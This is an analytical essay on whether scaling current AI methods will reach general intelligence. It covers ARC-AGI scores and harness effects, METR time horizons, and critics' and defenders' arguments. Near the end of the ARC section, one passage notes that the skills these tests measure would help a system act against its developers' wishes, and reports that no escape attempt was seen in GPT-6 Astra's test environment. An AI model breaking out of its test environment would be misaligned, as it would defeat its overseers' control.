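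After weighing this, Ho considered a software-driven explosion less likely than he had before, though he still gave about a 15% chance to a gain of five orders of magnitude in a year. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, supports his caution. The team reviewed past work and found that the largest advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate, so small experiments alone could not have produced them. Large numbers of automated researchers would therefore have to compete for the same chips.

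Better data may be an exception. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many of the past kinds of improvement in training text by trial and error, filtering the text in different ways and seeing which model does best. If most progress came from such work, AI may be able to accelerate it without deep new insight. The argument from history also has a general weakness, because past researchers had plenty of other reasons to use large amounts of compute, and nobody has tried to do without it with the help of thousands of AI assistants working tirelessly.

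The 2026 measurements are of the speed of progress, not of *r*. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI, which would mean that the feedback loop has begun. OpenAI found only a small increase, which suggests that the loop has barely begun. Neither result shows whether the doublings are getting shorter. To find out, someone would have to measure the same laboratory repeatedly and separate the effect of research done by AI from that of additional chips, which companies were also buying as fast as they could.

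AI companies hold the necessary records. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the automation of AI research the most relevant early sign of a rapid jump in capability. It recommends that laboratories track this automation in a standard format, because outsiders inferring it from indirect signals will do far worse. It also proposes that governments revise any plan based on long timelines once AI systems have substantially automated more than half of AI research. At present, a company that passed that point would know before anyone else and would have competitive reasons not to disclose it.

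## Tests that sceptics said scaling would not pass

Predictions are easier to judge than estimates of where past progress came from, which depend on incomplete records and disputed models. When a critic names a task that bigger models won't be able to do, anyone can test the next model on it. AI systems have now passed several of the best-known tests of this kind, though seldom through strict scaling alone.

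### Puzzles designed to resist memorisation

In 2019, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one easy puzzle, every area enclosed by green cells fills with yellow. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

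Chollet wanted to measure how well a system learns something new, rather than how much knowledge it has stored. A model trained on most of the internet may pass a law exam by drawing on similar questions in its training data. He therefore gave each puzzle its own rule and kept some puzzles secret. The rules use only ideas that young children grasp, such as objects, counting and symmetry.

These precautions make memorisation harder but not impossible, because developers can train on the public puzzles or generate thousands more in the same style. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colour numbering in its reasoning even though the prompt didn't mention it, so the model's training data probably included a good deal of ARC material.

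### Near zero for four years, then o3

*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that, on a test Chollet had published beforehand, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 scored close to zero, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3, so strict scaling had almost no effect on the scores. Much simpler programs that tried out combinations of basic operations had reached up to 50% years earlier.

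In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that OpenAI had not seen, sampling six answers per puzzle. With 1,024 samples per puzzle and 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%, roughly halving the number of wrong answers. ARC Prize later estimated that the first run cost about $26 per puzzle and the second $4,560. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

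Chollet concluded that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results". In his view, earlier language models could only retrieve procedures they had learned, while o3 combined learned procedures into new ones by searching through possible chains of reasoning. He was guessing about the search, since OpenAI had not published how o3 worked.

OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize did not test one without that training. OpenAI never released the tested version. The o3 that went on sale in April 2025 was a different version, and it scored 53% at its medium setting, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025). That is still far above GPT-4o's best score.

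### Two harder versions

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It kept the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules. Chollet had suggested that o3 might score below 30%, and by May the released o3 had scored 3.0%. ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later and replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out what each action does, infer what counts as winning, and plan how to win. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every frontier system scored below 1%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

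| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | 75.7% | – | – |
| May 2025 | o3 (released, medium) | 53% | 3.0% | – |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
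| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, the programs that show the game to the model and pass back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The 99.9% comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

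The latest scores are harder to interpret because ARC Prize's *Results* does not name the harness behind them. It lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October, then Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. It also lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches that model's Provider Adapter score, so the later figures may well come from that harness too. If so, they are not comparable with the 0.50% from March.

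The claim that "Humans solve 100%" also needs qualification because, although people can finish every game, the score depends on how few actions a player uses compared with a human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

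ARC Prize's own results contradict the claim that no language model has come close to succeeding on ARC-AGI. Afifi-Sabet makes this now outdated claim in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, which also repeats Chollet's 2024 opinion that language models are a dead end. In its post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed, the foundation calls the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" but declines to call it AGI.

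### What separated the failures from the passes

The ARC results include several comparisons in which part of the system stayed the same.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Known difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o, 5% | o3 preview, 75.7% | Training to reason, long reasoning at the time of use, practice on public puzzles |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro, 31% | The same model, 54% | Outside software that has the model check and revise its answers |
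| ARC-AGI-3, public games | GPT-5.6 Sol, 13.3% | The same model, 38.3% | Retained reasoning, condensed history |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | A new model, with few details published |
| ARC-AGI-3, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | The same model, 98.6% | Retained reasoning, condensed history |

OpenAI read records of GPT-5.6 Sol's games to find out why its score was low. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI then switched on two settings already used in its products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise old history. With both on, the score nearly tripled and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Chollet told The Decoder that such settings are acceptable if they are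 general-purpose and open to all customers, though he saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different ones.

Part of what had looked like an inability to learn was therefore forgetting caused by the test itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when it did no extended reasoning, well above its best score without the adapter. But the headline goes too far, because the new model mattered at least as much as the new harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help with memory and scored only 38.3% on the public games, and Astra beat it by 55 points on the Standard harness.

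Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the model's improvement came from scale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which both supporters and sceptics of scaling could cite in support of their views.

Sceptics count reasoning training, search and software tools as the new ideas they had been asking for, while defenders count them as scaling in the broad sense. The disagreement is easier to handle if we set a date by which a method must be known for its use to count as scaling. In 2020 nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could teach a language model to reason at length, so scaling the methods of 2020 did not pass ARC-AGI-1, and Chollet was right. That method was known by the end of 2024, and if developers mostly enlarged and refined it afterwards, then scaling the methods of 2024 passed two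 further tests that Chollet's team had deliberately made harder.

However, a model that did well on one version could still do badly on the next. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. This gap would make sense if some of the gains were specific to grid puzzles, although the games in ARC-AGI-3 also require a longer memory.

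Small systems with clever designs have also done respectably. The winner of the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize used a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026). *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. It scored 31.53% on a competition leaderboard when combined with a neural system. These results support the sceptics' claim that ideas can replace a great deal of compute, but both scores are far below the 92.5% that GPT-5.6 reached.

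### Predictions by LeCun and Marcus

LeCun made his best-known prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023, chatbots trained on text were answering correctly when asked what would happen to the object. The interview had by then put the answer online, which makes that exact question a poor test, but the models also handled variations of it, so the prediction failed. LeCun's broader point, that text leaves out much of what people know about the physical world, could still be true, and a robot would test it better than a chatbot.

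In a debate in March 2023 he predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive language models, which write one token after another. The prediction runs until 2028 but looks unlikely to come true, since the most widely used chatbots still work this way. One alternative is Inception's Mercury models, which refine a whole passage at once. In October 2026 Mercury 3 Preview scored 61.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.17% on ARC-AGI-3.

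Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) is harder to score because it gives no date for the wall and no measure of it. Readers who took the title to mean that progress was about to stall were wrong within a year. Marcus was more careful in the text, where he argued that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, that they don't measure comprehension, and that AI would need to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation. The last claim shows how vague the essay is as a forecast. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own symbolic shorthand. Marcus could call that symbol manipulation, and a defender of scaling could reply that nobody had built it in.

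He did better in December 2022 with a list of predictions about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He expected it to keep making things up, to reason unreliably and to fall short of AGI. OpenAI admitted the first two in its technical report, and hardly anyone disputes the third. He also expected that other programs would not be able to rely on its output. Developers were soon building software on top of GPT-4, but the reliability of that software depended on the task.

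The clearest wager is still open and runs until the end of 2027. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks in December 2024, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the deadline. One task is to master the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this, and OpenAI also says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended. But three of the ten tasks require a book, a screenplay and a scientific discovery worthy of major prizes. Marcus would win if AI failed only those three, so his victory would be weak evidence about whether AI could do most people's jobs.

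### Apple's collapsing puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published an experiment that many sceptics took as proof that reasoning models don't really reason. For *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) chose four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes

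$$2^{n}-1$$

moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 1,023 for ten.

The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same or similar models. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both solved almost none of the hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

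Small errors compound here, as in the arithmetic tests that Schaeffer and colleagues studied. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves the puzzle 88% of the time with seven discs, 36% of the time with ten and less than 2% of the time with twelve. Compounding errors can't be the whole explanation, though, because one model went wrong within about five moves in another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river.

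Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the river puzzles had no solution, since a boat for three cannot take six or more pairs across under the rules. Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. He also objected that the longest Hanoi solutions don't fit within the models' output limit. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens rules out a complete answer from 13 discs upwards, but not at ten discs, where the models had already failed. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves, models could write one for 15 discs. (He wrote the reply partly as a joke, with an AI model as co-author, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.)

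Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran two of the puzzles for *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models solved river puzzles with more than a hundred pairs when a solution existed. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because with that many pairs the boat must hold at least four, and repeating one short routine then solves them. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they were allowed to give the solution in stages.

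Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), they gave a small, older model the general strategy, asked for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among repeated samples. Apple's result therefore still describes how the models of early 2025 carried out long procedures unaided, but it was a poor guide to what systems built from such models could do. Meyerson's system succeeded by using extra compute in a way that a human had designed.

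### Longer tasks

Puzzles are a long way from ordinary work. METR's time horizons get closer by using tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR first records how long skilled people take. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

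METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every four and a half months. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the Mythos figure shows only that the model had reached that limit.

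Lower values are uncertain too. METR first estimated 137 minutes for GPT-5, then 214 with its revised set of tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling and cut recent estimates by up to a fifth. Errors of this size shift the trend by only a few months, because the overall rise is about two-hundredfold.

ARC scores stayed flat until reasoning models arrived, but METR's time horizon was already rising from seconds to minutes while developers were mainly enlarging pretraining. A sceptic citing ARC and an enthusiast citing METR can therefore draw opposite conclusions about strict scaling from the same models.

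### What sceptics can still point to

Reliability is the sceptics' strongest remaining example. METR originally gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success but only about 25 minutes at 80%. If the fitted curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5 would reach 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. METR has too few tasks to measure such high reliability directly, and newer models do much better. Still, an employer who needs work to be right nearly every time should expect a far shorter horizon than the 50% figure.

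Another test is learning on the job. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists continual learning, meaning carrying lessons from one level to the next, among the abilities the games require. Astra can clearly do this within a game, but it keeps what it learns in its notes and reasoning, and its parameters don't change. A new employee keeps improving for months, which is longer than any ARC game lasts. The adapter results suggest that better memory outside the model can partly close this gap, but they don't show by how much.

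Cost matters too, because Chollet's definition requires AGI to learn any human skill as *efficiently* as people do. Astra used fewer moves than most people, but at medium settings and above, a run through the test cost between about $17,000 and $48,000. ARC Prize calculates that a human player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game.

Open-ended research is the example that matters most for forecasts of runaway progress. ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check. But a researcher has to decide which question is worth asking and recognise a good answer without a marking scheme. This difference may help explain the gap Naam sees between OpenAI's data on real research and the forecasts.

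In 2024 Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. Neither is easy for ordinary humans, which may be a sign that tasks of the kind Chollet described are getting harder to find. The abilities that ARC-AGI-3 measures are also relevant to danger, because a system that can explore an unfamiliar environment, work out its rules and plan without instructions has much of what it would need to act against its developers' wishes. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of its test environment.

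## Arguments that new ideas are needed, and the replies

Someone can accept that AI has passed most of these tests and still think that scaling will not reach general intelligence. The best-known critics object to how language models learn and what they learn from, so their objections would apply even to a model that scored perfectly on every test. They agree much less about what should come next.

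### LeCun on compounding errors and the limits of text

LeCun's simplest argument concerns long answers. A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token has some probability ε of making the answer wrong. If these errors are independent and the model can never recover from one, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still right is:

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

The errors compound as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. If ε, the chance of an error at each token, is one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens has less than one chance in 20,000 of being correct throughout. Training can lower ε but never to zero, so LeCun concludes that such models will always be unreliable in long answers and that researchers should abandon them.

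The arithmetic is correct, but models can recover. Suppose a model that has gone wrong notices and gets back on track with probability ρ at each token. Over a long answer, the proportion of time it spends on track settles at:

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+\varepsilon}$$

If ε is 0.001 and ρ is 0.01, this is 91%, however long the answer is. LeCun's formula is the special case in which ρ is zero. Reasoning models do correct themselves, and their scores generally rise when they reason for longer, whereas his formula predicts that they would fall.

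Models don't always recover from their mistakes, though. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), gives an example in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview from November 2025. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and it apologises and introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. LeCun therefore points to a real weakness, but its size differs between models and can shrink with training.

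His other argument is that text contains too little information about the world. He compares a four-year-old child, who has been awake for 16,000 hours, with a language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. At about three bytes per token, the model's training data comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. If the child's optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has received about as much data from sight alone. LeCun concludes that most knowledge of how the world works never gets written down.

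However, bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. One moment's view is nearly the same as the next, whereas writers leave out most of what is obvious or dull. People born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still reason as well as sighted people. LeCun accepts that vision is highly redundant but thinks the redundancy helps, because a system can learn structure only from data that is partly predictable. Even if he is right, it follows only that text is not enough, and developers already train large transformers on video too.

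LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A model that predicts video pixel by pixel wastes computation on unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. JEPA instead turns a scene into a compact representation and predicts the representation of what comes next. LeCun wants to use JEPA to build a world model, which lets a system predict the likely results of an action before taking it.

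According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 could, on command, move objects it had never seen. So far, this kind of planning works only for short, specific tasks. LeCun has left Meta and founded AMI Labs to take it further. Transformer also notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working, and that Google DeepMind announced its own plans for "massive generative models" of the world in early 2025. World models could therefore become an addition to large companies' present systems rather than a replacement for them.

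### Marcus and Chollet on going beyond the training data

Marcus's argument goes back to experiments with small networks in the 1990s. He trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. A person who sees 1010 become 1010 and 0100 become 0100 guesses that the rule is to copy the input, and answers 1111 when given 1111. The network answered 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in its training examples.

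Marcus argues from such failures that networks learn patterns in the cases they have seen and go wrong on cases of a different kind. A general intelligence has to cope with new kinds of cases all the time. A symbolic rule such as "the output is whatever the input is" covers every case, so he thinks AI needs symbolic machinery alongside its networks.

One reply to the copying example is that modern transformers can learn to copy. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described circuits called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. These circuits work even on random sequences that weren't in the training data, so training can produce at least one general rule of the sort Marcus wanted, without anyone building it in. It is harder to test whether training produces all the rules that matter, because companies keep their training data secret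 and outsiders can't tell what falls outside it.

Marcus can also point out that companies already add symbolic tools. A speaker at the World Science Festival cited loops, conditionals and Python interpreters as "gadgets" that laboratories use because scaling alone has not produced AGI. A language model that writes a program and runs it is partly a symbolic system. But Python is more than thirty years old, and models learn when to use it through ordinary training. If AI needs no other symbolic machinery, Marcus was right that symbolic tools were necessary, but wrong to think that adding them required a different approach to research.

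Some critics argue from mathematical limits instead. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* (Dubach) cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues about attention, the part of a transformer that compares every token with every other. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, and the proof shows that no method can be much faster. This limits how much computation a transformer can save when reading a long text, but it doesn't rule out any particular ability. Researchers also have other designs, such as Mamba, whose computation grows only in proportion to length.

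The proof also assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, which is a conjecture. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mentions candidate refutations of the ordinary exponential time hypothesis from OpenAI and from Anthropic's Claude. If one of them is correct, the strong version is also false and the proof no longer holds.

Chollet's argument starts from a definition. He thinks intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, which is different from how many skills it has. Leaving out some of the weights in his 2019 formula, and counting only tasks that the system learns to do well enough, the idea is:

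$$\text{intelligence} \propto \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Suppose two programs play an unfamiliar board game equally well, one after ten practice games and the other after a million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. Developers can increase a program's skill by supplying more training data, so he argues that rising test scores don't show that a system is becoming more intelligent.

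This follows from the definition, but a system may not need to meet it to matter. A slow learner could still do every common job, or break into computers, if it had practised those tasks. It is also unclear how to count pretraining. A language model that masters a new game in a few moves is still a very inefficient learner if pretraining counts as experience, but it looks efficient if pretraining is more like evolution, which prepared human brains before birth. Chollet's argument is therefore stronger as an account of what current AI lacks than as a forecast of what it won't be able to do.

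### Sutton on imitation and experience

Sutton's essay made him a hero to people who believe in scaling, so many of them were surprised in 2025 when he rejected language models as a route to general intelligence. *Leading AI Researchers Challenge LLM Scaling Paradigm, Revise AGI Timelines* (2025) reports his objections that language models lack world models, continual learning and real goals.

He explained them in an interview with Patel that September. He argued that a language model learns what a person would probably write next but not what would happen next in the world, because its predictions have no consequences there. It also has no goal that would make one outcome better than another, so ordinary use gives it nothing to learn from, and its parameters stay fixed after release. Animals act, see what happens and adjust throughout their lives. Sutton expects machines that learn this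 way to overtake machines that imitate people.

Sutton's position is consistent with *The Bitter Lesson*, which favoured general methods that improve with more computation over methods that depend on human knowledge. Language models fit both descriptions, because they use enormous amounts of computation to absorb what people have written. Sutton still believes in scaling, but he thinks the field is scaling the wrong method. In his view, training on human text resembles the old practice of teaching chess programs what grandmasters know. It helps at first, but then the supply of human knowledge runs short, and a method that generates its own experience does better.

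In reply, defenders say that laboratories already combine the two methods. Patel argued after the interview that imitation makes reinforcement learning practical, because a system that couldn't write a sensible sentence would never stumble on a correct proof and earn a reward for it. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but may have been a necessary step towards something better. Go offers a precedent for each side. AlphaGo learned from human games before it played against itself, while its successor AlphaZero skipped the human games and became stronger. However, a game of Go is short and has a clear winner, so random play soon produces something to learn from, whereas random attempts at running a company would not.

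Current reinforcement learning answers only part of Sutton's objection. It lets models learn from the consequences of their actions during training, but they still stop learning once they are released.

### Hinton on models that make their own data

Sutton also rejects training models on text generated by other models, a popular remedy for the shortage of human text. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'* describes the research on both sides. In a 2024 paper in Nature, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their own output degrade, an effect known as model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors found that models collapsed when synthetic text replaced the human text, but not when it was added to the human text.

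Avoiding collapse is a low standard, because a model that copies another model's text may meet it without learning anything new. Hinton has a more ambitious idea, based on AlphaGo. In a StarTalk interview with Neil deGrasse Tyson (transcript in The Singju Post, 28 February 2026), he discussed how the program beat people by generating its own data, and whether language models will hit a ceiling when human text runs out. AlphaGo could not get far beyond human experts while it only imitated them, but once it played against itself, every game gave it new material.

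Hinton has suggested in several talks that reasoning could do the same for language. A model draws conclusions from statements it treats as true. If a conclusion contradicts another of those statements, at least one statement or reasoning step must be wrong, and training can adjust the parameters to remove the conflict. The model would learn without new human text.

The weak point in Hinton's argument is that a model's beliefs can be consistent and still false. In Go, the rules determine who won, regardless of the program's own evaluation. Proof checkers and test programs provide a similar check in mathematics and programming, the fields where reinforcement learning has worked best. In history or medicine, it would take new evidence from outside the model to reveal that its consistent beliefs were false. Hinton may therefore have shown why a shortage of text won't stop progress in some fields,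 while Sutton's demand for contact with the world still applies to the rest.

### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever's doubts attracted particular attention because he had been central to making scaling work. He co-created AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 started the deep learning boom, and was OpenAI's chief scientist when it trained GPT-3. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said that 100 times more scale would certainly make models different, but he doubted that it would transform everything. He therefore expects another age of research, "just with big computers".

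Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise much worse than people do. He describes two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He suspects that developers make this worse by choosing reinforcement-learning problems that look like the tests they want their models to do well on. This would help explain why models have had less economic effect than their high test scores suggest.

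One objection is that people only seem to learn quickly because evolution prepared them. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because a five-year-old already recognises cars well enough to drive, as he recalls from his own childhood. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them from few examples. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, and that machines could have one too.

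Sutskever says he has ideas about what this method is but can't discuss them for competitive reasons, so nobody outside his company can assess them. He does discuss one ingredient, a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, whereas a model in basic reinforcement learning gets no feedback until after its final answer. He thinks value functions will save compute but that models could learn the same things more slowly without them, so he doesn't regard them as the missing idea.

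The inference from mathematics is weaker than it looks, because people evolved language, spatial imagination and curiosity, which all help with algebra even though they didn't evolve for it. Sutskever also concedes that neurons may do more computation than researchers think. If so, part of the human advantage comes from scale, and bigger models might close the gap.

Sutskever has a stronger case when he says that ideas can be tested without the largest computers. AlexNet ran on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he equates to about two of today's. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had confirmed its value at larger and larger scales. The small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this objection, since the transformer's advantage appeared to grow with scale. A laboratory with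 modest computers could therefore have the right idea and fail to recognise it. Sutskever also has a commercial interest in the question, because SSI has raised $3 billion, less than OpenAI reportedly spends on experiments in a year.

He expects a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. *Leading AI Researchers Challenge LLM Scaling Paradigm, Revise AGI Timelines* presents this as a delay of 5 to 20 years, a much more pessimistic claim. If the system arrives in 5 years, the age of research would be over by 2030.

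### Hassabis, Altman and what counts as a breakthrough

Hassabis has at times said there is about an even chance that scaling known techniques will be enough for AGI, and that otherwise one or two breakthroughs will be needed. In an interview with Big Technology, he said it "remains to be seen", but that if pushed he would side with those who think breakthroughs are necessary. Besides the gaps he has named elsewhere, he wants models to use their memory more efficiently by storing only what is important, as the brain does. He supports scaling today's systems as far as possible either way, because he says they will be at least a key component of AGI.

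Hassabis's colleagues Genewein et al. describe the current paradigm as pretraining a large transformer on human data and fine-tuning it, then freezing its parameters and improving its answers with test-time compute and tools. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that this is not enough for human-level AGI, but say that many researchers are already working on the missing parts, including continual learning and much longer memory. They class these as *evolutions* of the paradigm and reserve *paradigm shift* for something like a completely new architecture or training procedure. Most of what Hassabis calls possible breakthroughs would count as evolutions by this definition, so he could be right that AGI needs two more breakthroughs even if the field doesn't have to change direction.

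In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a room of students, "I bet there is another new architecture to find", a remark that critics of scaling seized on. He expected the new architecture to be as big a gain as transformers were over the older LSTM design, and said he would look for a "mega breakthrough" of this sort.

Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, read this as an admission that scaling won't lead to AGI, and as a retreat from Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, to know how to build it. But in the quoted remark Altman said only that a better architecture probably exists, and he could believe that while also thinking the present one is good enough. By some accounts, he told the same students that the second-years among them would graduate into a world with AGI. Marcus also counted a delayed model at Meta and Elon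 Musk's comment that his company xAI was "not built right" as signs that insiders are losing faith in pure scaling, but both could reflect mismanagement rather than a problem with scaling.

Other executives' doubts are real but limited. Fortune (2025) quotes Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, as saying in late 2024 that scaling laws are "not physical laws". That is true, and it means the laws could fail, but it isn't evidence that they have. Sutskever had earlier said that the returns from pretraining had levelled off. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, responded that pretraining is only one stage in building a modern system, so AI can keep improving when that stage stops producing gains.

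### The case for known methods

Amodei defends scaling mainly from experience. In 2017 he wrote a note called *The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis*, which listed the few things he thought mattered, including the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that a model can keep getting better at. He thought most other clever ideas would make little difference. He told Patel in February 2026 that he still believed this, and that reinforcement learning was now improving steadily with compute, as pretraining had.

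Amodei also answered the objection that models can't learn on the job. He places pretraining between evolution and a person's own learning, so he thinks it is misleading to compare the amount of text a model needs with what one child hears. After release, a model can still learn from what it reads while working. A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. A new employee can learn a good deal in that time. Amodei thinks this may be enough for most work even if nobody solves continual learning.

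Critics have repeatedly named obstacles that were later overcome, which supports Amodei in one respect. But his list is broad enough to include new ideas. Rewarding a model for correct chains of reasoning counts as another objective that can scale, although researchers first had to find a way to make it work. If the next advance needs a different objective, Amodei could say that his hypothesis had allowed for it, and Sutton could say that his criticism had too.

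Genewein and colleagues examine what could happen after AGI, so their report doesn't show that scaling will lead to AGI. They consider four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which they describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The routes are further scaling, paradigm shifts, large groups of AI agents working together, and AI that improves AI. They expect progress on several routes at once, with advances on one helping the others.

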